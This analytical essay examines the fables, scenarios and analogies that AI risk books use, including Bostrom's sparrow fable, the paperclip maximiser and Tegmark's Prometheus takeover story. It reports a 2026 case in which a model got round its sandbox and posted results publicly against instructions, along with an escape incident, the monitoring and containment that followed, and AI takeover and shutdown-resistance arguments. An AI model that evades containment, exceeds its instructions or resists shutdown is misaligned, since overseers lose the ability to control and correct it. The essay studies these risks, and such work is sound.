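# Fables, fictional prologues and parables in AI risk books: what they argue and whether they persuade

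## What kinds of story do the AI risk books tell, and what can a story prove?

Writers who warn the public about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue partly through invented stories and comparisons. Four widely read examples are *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All five writers think machines more capable than people could escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. They disagree about how likely this is and what to do about it.

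Bostrom's book opens with an animal tale, before covering the routes to such machines, the reasons to expect catastrophe by default, and the strategies that might prevent it. In *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), a flock sets out to find an owl egg, hoping for a strong helper, and puts off the question of how to tame an owl. Tegmark opens with a much longer story, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a company, builds an AI named Prometheus. According to Leonardo Impett's summary in *New Left Review*, Prometheus earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online market for small paid tasks), releases animated films, manipulates elections and finally brings about a world state that the company runs.

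Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, relies more on comparisons than on plots. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that the arrival of much greater intelligence would be the biggest event in human history, and he wants readers to see why it could also be the last and what people can do to prevent that. Yudkowsky and Soares are the bleakest of the five. They argue that if anyone builds a machine that intelligent with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Many of their chapters open with short parables, and the middle of their book follows one fictional AI from its training to the end of humanity.

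These authors share some vocabulary. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. The *control problem* is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. *Alignment* means giving an AI system goals that match what people want. It is one approach to the control problem; another is to restrict what the system can do, for instance by letting it only answer questions. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, repeats an example of failed alignment from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

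The remaining term concerns speed. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a set of notes for an online reading group, lays out Bostrom's scheme for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a *fast takeoff* minutes to days. Bostrom models the process with a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

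Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to that effort. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays fixed, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one. The speed matters a great deal because people who have only days to respond cannot learn from a mistake and try again.

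### Fables, scenarios, parables and analogies

The sparrow story is a *fable*, a short invented tale, often with animals, that illustrates a general lesson. Tegmark's prologue is a *scenario*, a longer fictional account of how events could unfold step by step. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly write *parables*, short tales or dialogues that they place beside an argument to make one step of it easier to accept. This use is close to the word's origin, which Turner (1996) traces in *The Literary Mind* to a Greek verb for tossing one thing alongside another. Turner himself uses "parable" more broadly, for any projection of one story onto another.

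An *analogy* is a claim that what holds in a familiar case (the source) also holds in the case at issue (the target), because the two share a relevant relation. It need not be a story. In a well-known example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligence. The machine does not have to resemble a human being, as long as it stands to humans roughly as humans stand to gorillas. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) defines analogy similarly, as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

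Fables and parables usually contain an analogy that the reader has to work out. Turner's example is the vizier in the *Thousand and One Nights*, who wants to stop his daughter Shahrazad from marrying a murderous king. He tells her about a donkey who gave an ox clever advice on avoiding work and ended up pulling the plough in the ox's place. He never says that she is the donkey. Readers match a story to a situation so easily that they hardly notice doing it, and the matching is loose. Turner points out that "When the cat's away, the mice will play" fits an office, a classroom, a marriage, or a security program and the viruses it should catch. Two people can therefore enjoy the same fable and draw different lessons from it. A scenario leaves less room for this because it is already about AI, companies and elections, and the main question is whether each step could happen.

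Each of these devices can illustrate a claim that the author argues for elsewhere, supply a reason for the claim, or make it felt, and some do more than one of these. Russell's joke about aliens illustrates a claim and makes it felt without adding a reason. He had been telling audiences that news of an alien landing in thirty to fifty years would cause worse than pandemonium, while the prospect of superintelligent AI was causing very little stir. For a later talk he turned the point into an exchange of emails, in which the aliens announce their visit and receive humanity's out-of-office reply. The emails add no evidence, but they make the neglect look ridiculous. The gorilla comparison has a better claim to be a reason, because gorillas exist and do depend on human decisions.

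Readers can mistake a vivid story for an argument. Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation" and suspect that it lowers resistance to the story's message.

### How to test an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. The source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target must have that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a formal rule, such as counting similarities, that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be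 absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so.

Mary Hesse, whose 1966 book shaped the modern discussion, wrote analogies out as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row shows a similarity between the two, and the connections down each column explain why one feature goes with another. Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy: the two cases share observable properties, the connections down the column are causal, and nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. These conditions are probably too strict. Analogies in mathematics involve no causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, although no known cause connected the twelve to the thirteenth.

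Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, loosens the conditions and keeps the central idea, which is that a good analogy states a clear relationship capable of generalising. There has to be a definite connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature that the argument projects onto the target. There also has to be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference standing in the way. In practice this comes down to four questions:

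1. What is the source, and what is the target?
2. Which relation does the author carry over from one to the other?
3. Why should that relation hold in the target?
4. What differences do we know of, and do any of them affect the relation?

Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon shows how to apply these questions. In 1610 he saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The source is the Earth, the target is the moon, and the relation is that high ground catches the sun before the low ground around it. This should hold on the moon because light and shadow behave the same way in both places. The moon is smaller than the Earth and barren, but neither difference prevents a peak from lighting up early, although the moon's size matters for calculating how high the mountains are. The argument therefore passes the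 test, and Galileo also got a reasonable estimate of the heights.

Thomas Reid's argument of 1785 does much worse. Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets circle the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that they might well be inhabited. The source and the target are clear enough, but Reid did not explain how having a moon, for example, helps a planet support life, so the third question has no answer.

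The fourth question needs care because a difference can strengthen an analogy as well as weaken it. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and in that respect less like Antarctica, but the warmth makes life on ancient Mars more plausible, since cold makes life harder to sustain. A critic who points out a difference therefore has to say whether it strengthens or weakens the analogy. Bostrom and Russell each name a difference in their own analogies. Bostrom says that humans "get to make the first move", which gorillas never did, and Russell remarks that people have some say over AI and none over aliens. Both differences make the bad outcome less certain, which gives Bostrom and Russell a reason to offer practical advice.

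Invented sources raise a further difficulty because the writer of a fable decides how every animal behaves, whereas Galileo could not choose how mountains look at sunrise. If a relation holds in the tale only because the author wrote it that way, readers need another reason to expect it in the real world.

### What a story can show

A story can refute the claim that something cannot happen, because a single coherent course of events in which it does happen is enough. For example, someone may believe that a program on a computer could never affect the physical world. A story in which the program earns money and hires people answers that person directly, provided each step is possible. That condition matters because a novelist can slip an impossible step into half a sentence. The essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule of thumb that a thought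 experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality.

A story can show that an event is possible, but not how likely it is. A story about a woman who buys a lottery ticket and wins refutes the claim that nobody can win, but it would read the same whether her chance was one in ten or one in ten million.

On the Bayesian account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, given what is already known. This happens only if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A good writer could produce a gripping and coherent story about a superintelligence taking over whether takeover was nearly certain or very unlikely, so the story's existence is not evidence either way. The exception is for a reader who had never thought of some route to disaster, and so had in effect given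 it a probability of zero. That reader has good reason to raise the probability after reading about it, but the story gives no basis for deciding how far. People tend to judge this badly by intuition, because of what Bostrom calls good-story bias (judging futures likelier because they make good stories) and the conjunction fallacy (rating a detailed description as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it).

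An analogy with a real source is somewhat stronger, because the source is at least a fact about the world. But philosophers distinguish two senses of "plausible". A claim can be probable to some degree, or it can merely have passed an initial screening and deserve investigation. Many respectable analogies aim at the second. Darwin said that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and then asked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Bartha's defence of analogical reasoning covers only the weaker sense.

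Brundage reached a similar verdict on *Superintelligence*. He thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can go on ignoring the risks of AI. He found the analogies and arguments about the likelihood of a rapid takeoff followed by a global takeover provocative, but considered the issue unsettled. He cited objections about how innovation works. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in 2014 that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly outrun the rest of the world. Grace looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up a technology. In renewable energy, where public funding had jumped around 1980, she found surprisingly little relation between the money and the measures of progress, some of which followed an almost straight line. One case from another industry cannot settle how fast AI will develop either,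 but unlike a story, it is evidence that could have come out differently.

### Intuition pumps

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for stories that convince without proof. He was replying to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written rules, and concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett thought the story persuaded people by misleading them. He said in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996) that intuition pumps are "not arguments, they're stories", and that instead of a conclusion they produce a feeling of sudden understanding.

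Dennett did not condemn all intuition pumps. He counted Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature among them, and thought they were full of holes as arguments but invaluable for organising thought about a problem. In a filmed lecture, *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he likens them to Aesop's fables because they are meant to have a moral. He worried about the simplification that every such story needs. Leaving out irrelevant complications is fair, but sometimes the oversimplification itself produces the intuition, and he and Douglas Hofstadter warned in *The Mind's I* that we should then mistrust the conclusion.

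Hofstadter's remedy was to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". A reader can change the size of the system in the Chinese Room or the speed at which the man works, or describe the whole program where Searle describes single slips of paper, and see whether it still seems obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Dennett thought it no longer did. Readers can test the owl and Prometheus stories in the same way, by changing the animal, the pace of events or the number of rival machines and checking whether the story is still alarming.

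Very small changes to the wording of a thought experiment can matter. Hofstadter complained that Searle's phrase "bits of paper" led readers to underestimate the program by many orders of magnitude, but he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips". Searle protested furiously that this misrepresented his argument. Dennett answered that if so slight a change could break the thought experiment, everyone whose intuitions it was meant to pump ought to know.

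## What does Bostrom's sparrow fable argue, and why has it no ending?

Bostrom's sparrow fable fills about a page before the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. One evening in the nest-building season, a flock of tired sparrows imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help build nests, look after the old and the young, give advice and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, the elder-bird, proposes sending scouts in all directions to find an abandoned owlet or an egg, and adds that a crow chick or a baby weasel might also do. He thinks this could be the best thing to happen to the flock since the opening of "the Pavilion of Unlimited Grain in yonder backyard", presumably a bird feeder.

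Only Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, objects. He asks whether they should learn how to tame owls before they bring one home. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. Scronkfinkle protests that the plan is flawed, but the flock has already taken off. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find it as difficult as Pastus said, especially without an owl to practise on, and they work in constant fear that the others will return with an egg before they have worked out how to tame an owl. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes the fable's last line, which begins "It is not known how the story ends". Bostrom then dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

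Bostrom prints no key to the story, but he gives a strong hint when he has the remaining sparrows look for a solution to "the control problem", which is his book's own technical term. The rest of the key is easy to fill in:

| In the fable | In the case of AI |
|---|---|
| The sparrows | Humanity |
| The owl | A superintelligence |
| Help with nests, the old and the young | The benefits people hope for |
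| The neighbourhood cat | Other dangers that a superintelligence could guard against |
| The search for an egg | Research that makes AI more capable |
| The crow chick and the baby weasel | Other routes to superintelligence |
| Taming | Solving the control problem |
| Pastus | Leaders who put safety off until later |
| Scronkfinkle and the few who stay | People who warn of the danger, and the few who work on it |

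The crow chick and the weasel are the animals whose meaning is least obvious. They seem to stand for the routes besides AI that Bostrom covers in his early chapters, which Brundage lists as fast emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, and vast networks of people and machines. Pastus does not much mind which animal the scouts bring back, but crows and weasels also raid nests, so the flock would still have to tame either one.

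### Control before capability

Pastus and Scronkfinkle agree that taming an owl is hard. Pastus treats this as a reason to put the job off, but a long job with a deadline should start early. Suppose the flock needs ten years to find and raise an owl, and fifteen years to learn how to tame one. If it starts both jobs now, it will live with an untamed owl for five years. If it follows Pastus's plan and starts learning to tame only after it has raised the owl, it will live with an untamed owl for fifteen. By starting both now, the flock could also avoid the five-year gap if it searched more slowly or put more birds to work on taming.

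Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom worries the control problem will take longer to solve than the AI will take to build, though nobody knows how long either will take. Bostrom also doubts that people will get a clear warning. In one scenario he described, researchers work for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot". They may then be a single step from something radically superintelligent, because the brains of a fool and a genius are almost identical.

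Some computer scientists gave much the same answer as Pastus. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had once explored the questions and decided they were too remote to think about productively. Brundage answered this kind of argument when he complained that newspaper articles listing the limitations of present AI missed Bostrom's point, which was that the work is hard enough to justify starting now even if highly intelligent machines are decades away.

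Later in the book, Bostrom states the argument directly as the "principle of differential technological development", which says society should hold back dangerous technologies, especially those that add to the risk of human extinction, and speed up those that reduce that risk. Brundage found the principle hard to disagree with but thought Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. Scronkfinkle has the same trouble, since he is right about the order of work but cannot get the flock to wait, and the birds who stay behind have no influence over the search.

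### Bostrom's aims, and the missing ending

In *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch asked Bostrom what he had wanted the book to achieve. Bostrom said he had wanted to draw attention to the possibility that AI could threaten human survival, break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on, and give a more realistic picture of humanity's future. By the time of the interview, he considered the first aim achieved. He had no particular audience in mind and wrote for an earlier version of himself.

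Bostrom also told Fitch that AI developers and safety researchers should ideally become one community. He feared that developers who felt vilified would unite in denying that there was any risk. The fable is tactful toward developers. Pastus is careless but means well, and the flock wants an owl partly to care for its old and young.

It is not clear how much of this Bostrom planned. He said his fables and poems "arrive intuitively" and reflect his view of the world, which he has drawn mostly from analytic work. He is wary of fiction as a guide to the future because of good-story bias, and he told Khatchadourian he had never been keen on stories that only present "wow" ideas.

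Bostrom had written an earlier fable, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon demands a daily tribute of human lives and the kingdom grows so used to paying that its wise men defend the arrangement. The people eventually build a missile and kill the dragon, and the king grieves for those an earlier start would have saved. The dragon represents ageing, and Khatchadourian describes the fable as a moral case for medically engineered immortality. Bostrom finished that story and stated its moral, which is to hurry. In the sparrow fable, he wants one line of research to wait for another, and he stops before anyone learns the outcome.

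Bostrom thinks that catastrophe is the default outcome but that preparation could prevent it, and a definite ending would have undercut that argument. If the owl ate the sparrows, the fable would be a prediction of doom, and if the few who stayed behind succeeded, readers could relax. The missing ending leaves readers in the same position as those few sparrows, who still have some time but do not know how much.

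Anthropic's chief executive takes a similar view of real AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

Bostrom leaves the ending open, but his dedication clearly sides with the sparrow who raised the problem and those who took it up. The dedication is also somewhat self-mocking, since its hero is a nervous bird whom almost nobody listens to.

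### How well does the comparison hold?

The sparrows that want to raise an owl stand for humanity building a superintelligence. The one parallel Bostrom draws is that a group raises something that will become stronger than the group itself, and must settle how it will behave before that happens. Readers of the fable accept the need for this at once because they know owls eat small birds. A machine has no such appetite, so Bostrom needs another reason to think it would be dangerous.

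Bostrom argues in the body of the book that superintelligence could be dangerous, using two theses that Brundage summarises. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a being as clever as Einstein could in principle want only to count blades of grass. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, many of the same intermediate goals are useful to beings with very different final goals. These include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Even the grass-counter has a reason to resist being switched off. If both theses are true, a superintelligence could be dangerous without any wish to do harm.

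The owl therefore leads readers to Bostrom's conclusion for the wrong reason. Someone who pictures a predator will expect a hostile machine, and may stop worrying on hearing that machines feel no hostility. Bostrom told Fitch that the tendency to think of such systems as human-like is a big barrier to understanding them. He pointed out that "empathy" can mean understanding what other people feel or caring about it. Psychopaths are often good at understanding what others feel but don't care about it. He expects an advanced AI to be like this too, unless its designers manage to make it care.

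A second difference is that the sparrows have to find an owl and take it as evolution made it, while people build their AI and can try to choose its goals. With current methods this advantage is smaller than it sounds, because developers train a neural network on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its behaviour by hand. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares stress that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Collier answers in *More Was Possible*, a review of their book, that this may count against them, because the most advanced models learn from human writing and pick up human values and ways of thinking from it. The fable has no equivalent to this, since an owl's nature does not come from sparrows.

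Finally, the fable has one flock and one owl. With several rival flocks, Scronkfinkle could persuade his own and another could still bring back an egg, so this difference makes the real problem harder. Several owls might make it easier, if they restrained each other, or harder, if they agreed to divide the sparrows among themselves. Collier notes that even *AI 2027*, a relatively extreme scenario, forecasts several competing AIs that become more capable over years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving.

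### Should the sparrows never raise an owl?

Many readers will conclude that sparrows should leave owls alone, which is obviously right for real sparrows. Scronkfinkle comes close to saying this when he warns that the plan "will surely be our undoing". Another writer, who linked to Bostrom's extract on his publisher's blog, compared superintelligence to "a man-eating shark inside our computers", an animal nobody would try to tame.

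Scronkfinkle proposes that the sparrows study how to tame an owl before they bring one home, and Bostrom likewise wants machine intelligence to be developed. Khatchadourian heard him tell AI researchers at the Royal Society that failing to develop it fully would be a tragedy. He called the technology the portal that humanity has to pass through to realise its long-term potential. In the interview with Fitch, he said that the "huge prize that is ours to lose" justifies taking every precaution.

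Bostrom's choice of an owl weakens his argument. He needed an animal that sparrows would fear, but because owls eat sparrows, it is hard to believe that any amount of study would make the plan to raise one sensible. The fable would better suit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop the construction of superintelligence altogether.

### An owl to practise on

The sparrows who stay behind are handicapped by "the absence of an actual owl to practice on". This fairly described the field in 2014, when people who studied the control problem had to reason about machines that did not exist. It also gives Pastus a better argument than the one he uses. He could have argued that nobody will learn to tame owls just by thinking about it, so the flock needs an owl before it can make progress.

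Researchers now have AI systems that can hold a conversation, write software and work alone for days. None is a superintelligence, but they may be good enough to practise on. One of the main disagreements about AI risk is whether lessons from these systems will still hold for much stronger ones.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that people will be able to correct problems with AI as they appear. The essay was published by Mechanize, the AI company the three founded. They point out that cars, planes and electricity became safer because engineers built successive versions and fixed what went wrong. They expect the same of AI because many levels of capability lie between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but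 it could not wipe out humanity. AIs in this middle range will be able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people will see problems and be able to correct them. They say this is already happening, and that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and patched the problems it observed, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

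Collier reaches a similar conclusion from the pace of progress. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. She recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and observes that it has spent plenty of time there.

Yudkowsky and Soares think practice fails at "the gap between before and after", which they call the central difficulty in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and after it the AI could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try". Yudkowsky told Collier, in response to an earlier version of her review, that this argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. She disagrees and finds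 the argument very hard to believe without some radical discontinuity.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares support the point about speed with the example of trying to enslave a brood of unfriendly dragons. It would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because once mature they would "look at each other and nod" and then roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slower growth would make them easier to make safe. This is a good objection to treating the dragons as evidence, since Yudkowsky and Soares made up how they behave.

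The comparison does, however, illustrate a reasonable point. A young dragon that dislikes its keepers has reason to behave as well as one that likes them, because it would lose a fight. Its good behaviour therefore reveals little about what it will do when it can win. Slow growth gives the keepers more years to observe the dragon, but all of those years come before it is strong enough to win. This assumes that the dragons are unfriendly from the start and that all of them are clever enough to wait. Barnett and his co-authors are in effect relying on some dragons attacking too early, which would reveal the danger while the keepers can still do something about it.

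OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some support to both sides. It describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. In one case, it had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions of its sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems) and posted them on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

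OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

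The episode gives Barnett and his co-authors an excellent example of learning by iteration, but it also casts doubt on their claim that control steadily improves. The more capable model stayed within its limits less than its predecessors had, and tests built around weaker models did not reveal this. OpenAI could repair the problem because the failure did so little damage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a failure that leaves nobody able to repair it.

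More trouble followed within a month. On 18 August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Scronkfinkle also wanted safety worked out first, although OpenAI adopted this order only after it had built powerful models. The same document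 raises a milder version of the worry about the gap, conceding that such safety arguments will be hard to make rigorous because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When its staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training now runs without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

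Most of these research-stage measures are closer to caging the owl than to taming it. Bostrom told Fitch that keeping an AI in a box or withholding information from it should be only an extra precaution. The main task is to give the system the right motives, so that it remains safe even if it gets out. Laboratories can practise containment on present models and quickly find out whether it works, because they can detect an escape. Good motives are harder to check, since a model motivated to please its developers and one that is only waiting for its chance may behave identically in every test. Practice has clearly made current systems safer, but it has not yet shown how a system will behave once people can no longer correct it.

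### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's paperclip example has become better known than the sparrows, and it avoids the trouble with the owl's appetite. In his paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine isn't hostile to people, but they and everything they need are made of material it can use. Bostrom returned to the example in *Superintelligence*, where the AI starts out managing production in a factory.

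The paperclip example combines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. A brilliant machine has a worthless goal, which still gives it a reason to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. The goal could be something other than paperclips. Bostrom described the general danger to Fitch as "endless paperclips, or some machine that optimizes the universe" for another goal that people would regard as completely worthless.

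Asking an AI for a limited number of paperclips may not make it safe. Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making at least a million. Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and everything else is worth 0, so the value of any plan is the probability that it succeeds. After making a million paperclips, the AI cannot be certain that it counted correctly. By this measure, a plan that raises the probability of success from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is better than stopping, even if it uses up the planet. The argument assumes an AI that pursues a single goal and gives no weight to anything else. The example doesn't show whether training produces AIs like that.

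In popular retellings of the paperclip story, the machine often takes a request for paperclips too literally, and the lesson is to be careful what you wish for. Bostrom encouraged this reading when he compared AI to the genies of fairy tales in a conversation with Khatchadourian. Yudkowsky, who also used the paperclip image early on, later said he had meant something else. In his version, the developers aim for a sensible goal, but the system ends up with an arbitrary one that nobody chose, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. More careful wording would not prevent this.

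A machine clever enough to conquer the world would understand that people find paperclips pointless, but this would not give it a reason to care, just as a psychopath can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. Some people object that the machine must be stupid if it doesn't see that paperclips are pointless. They assume that great intelligence brings good goals, which the example is meant to question.

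The designer Frank Lantz came closer to the original in his browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017). The player acts as the machine, starting by making paperclips one click at a time and ending by using up the universe. In a talk the same year, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross compared corporations to paperclip maximisers. The comparison fits their single-minded pursuit of a goal, but governments can regulate a corporation or break it up, which nobody could do to Bostrom's machine.

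## What happens in Tegmark's Omega story, and what does it assume?

In the prelude to *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines a company that no government can regulate or break up, because its plans come from an AI that outthinks every government. The Omega Team is a small group inside a firm that makes its money from ordinary AI products. Their colleagues think they are dreamers, decades away from building a general AI. The Omegas encourage this because they have almost succeeded, and they believe that governments would kidnap them or steal their code if the secret came out. They go ahead anyway because they think someone less idealistic will build it if they don't do it first, which is much the same reason that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project.

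Their AI, Prometheus, is still far behind people at many things, but the team has made it extremely good at programming AI systems. They took this strategy from the mathematician Irving Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) had already used this idea in an opening story. Its first chapter, "The Busy Child", is about an AI that repeatedly improves itself while its makers keep it disconnected from the internet.

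Tegmark gives times and sums for most of the early steps:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | The team starts Prometheus, which is slightly worse than they are at programming AI but vastly faster |
| 10 a.m. | Prometheus finishes the first redesign of itself |
| 2 p.m. | Version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks |
| Friday night | Version 10.0 starts to earn money from online piecework |
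| Sunday night | The team watches the first film that Prometheus has made |
| The next Friday | A streaming site opens with three animated series |
| One month later | The site takes in $10 million a day |
| Three months after opening | It takes in over $100 million a day |
| Within a year of the start | The Omegas run free news channels around the world |
| After about two years | They have far better computer hardware than anyone else, and their news channels begin to push a political programme |
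| Later, with no date | Parties that back the programme win election after election, and a world government emerges |

The piecework comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task on offer. The team has it write a small program for each kind, and runs these programs on rented computers under the names of thousands of invented people. Every dollar spent on computing brings in more than two dollars, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles every eight hours and grows eightfold each day. At this rate, less than $20,000 on Friday night would yield a profit of $1 million on Sunday, so the story's arithmetic works. A million dollars a day is about as much as the Omegas can earn there without attracting attention.

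The Omegas next consider computer games, and expect that a game costing $1 million to create could bring in $250 million in a week. A security specialist on the team talks them out of it. Prometheus has no internet connection, only a local copy of much of the web, and its piecework programs run inside a simulated computer called Pandora's Box. A program that transcribes a recording receives one audio file and returns one text file, and the team then wipes the box so that the program cannot learn from one job to the next. A game would need full access to the customer's machine, and nobody could be sure what else a program by Prometheus would do there. The Omegas therefore choose films, which they consider safe to release.

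The films pay for research. Prometheus writes reports on new physical effects and manufacturing methods, and the team gives them to hired engineers, presenting them as the work of colleagues at other sites. Companies with no visible connection to one another bring out better batteries, cheap solar panels and a cancer drug. Their robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The companies become popular by hiring many of the displaced workers for community projects.

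The news channels carry no advertising and do excellent local reporting, and they eventually become the most trusted in the world. Then they promote seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government services, military cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these weaken national governments, and the companies take over the services that governments drop. Tegmark explains the popularity of these changes by noting that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so doubling their income would cost just another 4%. Eventually a charity that the companies founded, the Humanitarian Alliance, has a larger budget than all governments combined and does most of their work. Tegmark stops before the Omegas reveal what they want to do with their power. He asks readers whether something like this could happen and whether they would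 want it to.

### Who is in control?

Throughout the prelude, Prometheus does what the team asks. The danger is that the team, a handful of people nobody chose, comes to rule the world. They bribe politicians, spread disinformation about their own business, and remove the last dictators through coups and uprisings. Most people are better off, and polls show that they know it. The story is more interesting than one about an obvious tyranny because the reader has to work out what is wrong. The public cannot vote the Omegas out because it does not know they exist, and it has no protection if they change their minds or someone worse replaces them.

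The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) examines a related danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the risk that AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, that would require only human-level AI.

Tegmark changes the Omega story in his fourth chapter. In one version, which the study guide SuperSummary describes as more sinister, the team uses Prometheus to set up a police state. In another, Prometheus breaks free and takes over. Johnson (2026), in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'*, notes that this takeover proceeds much like the Omegas' own, so the same plan works whether the team or Prometheus is in charge.

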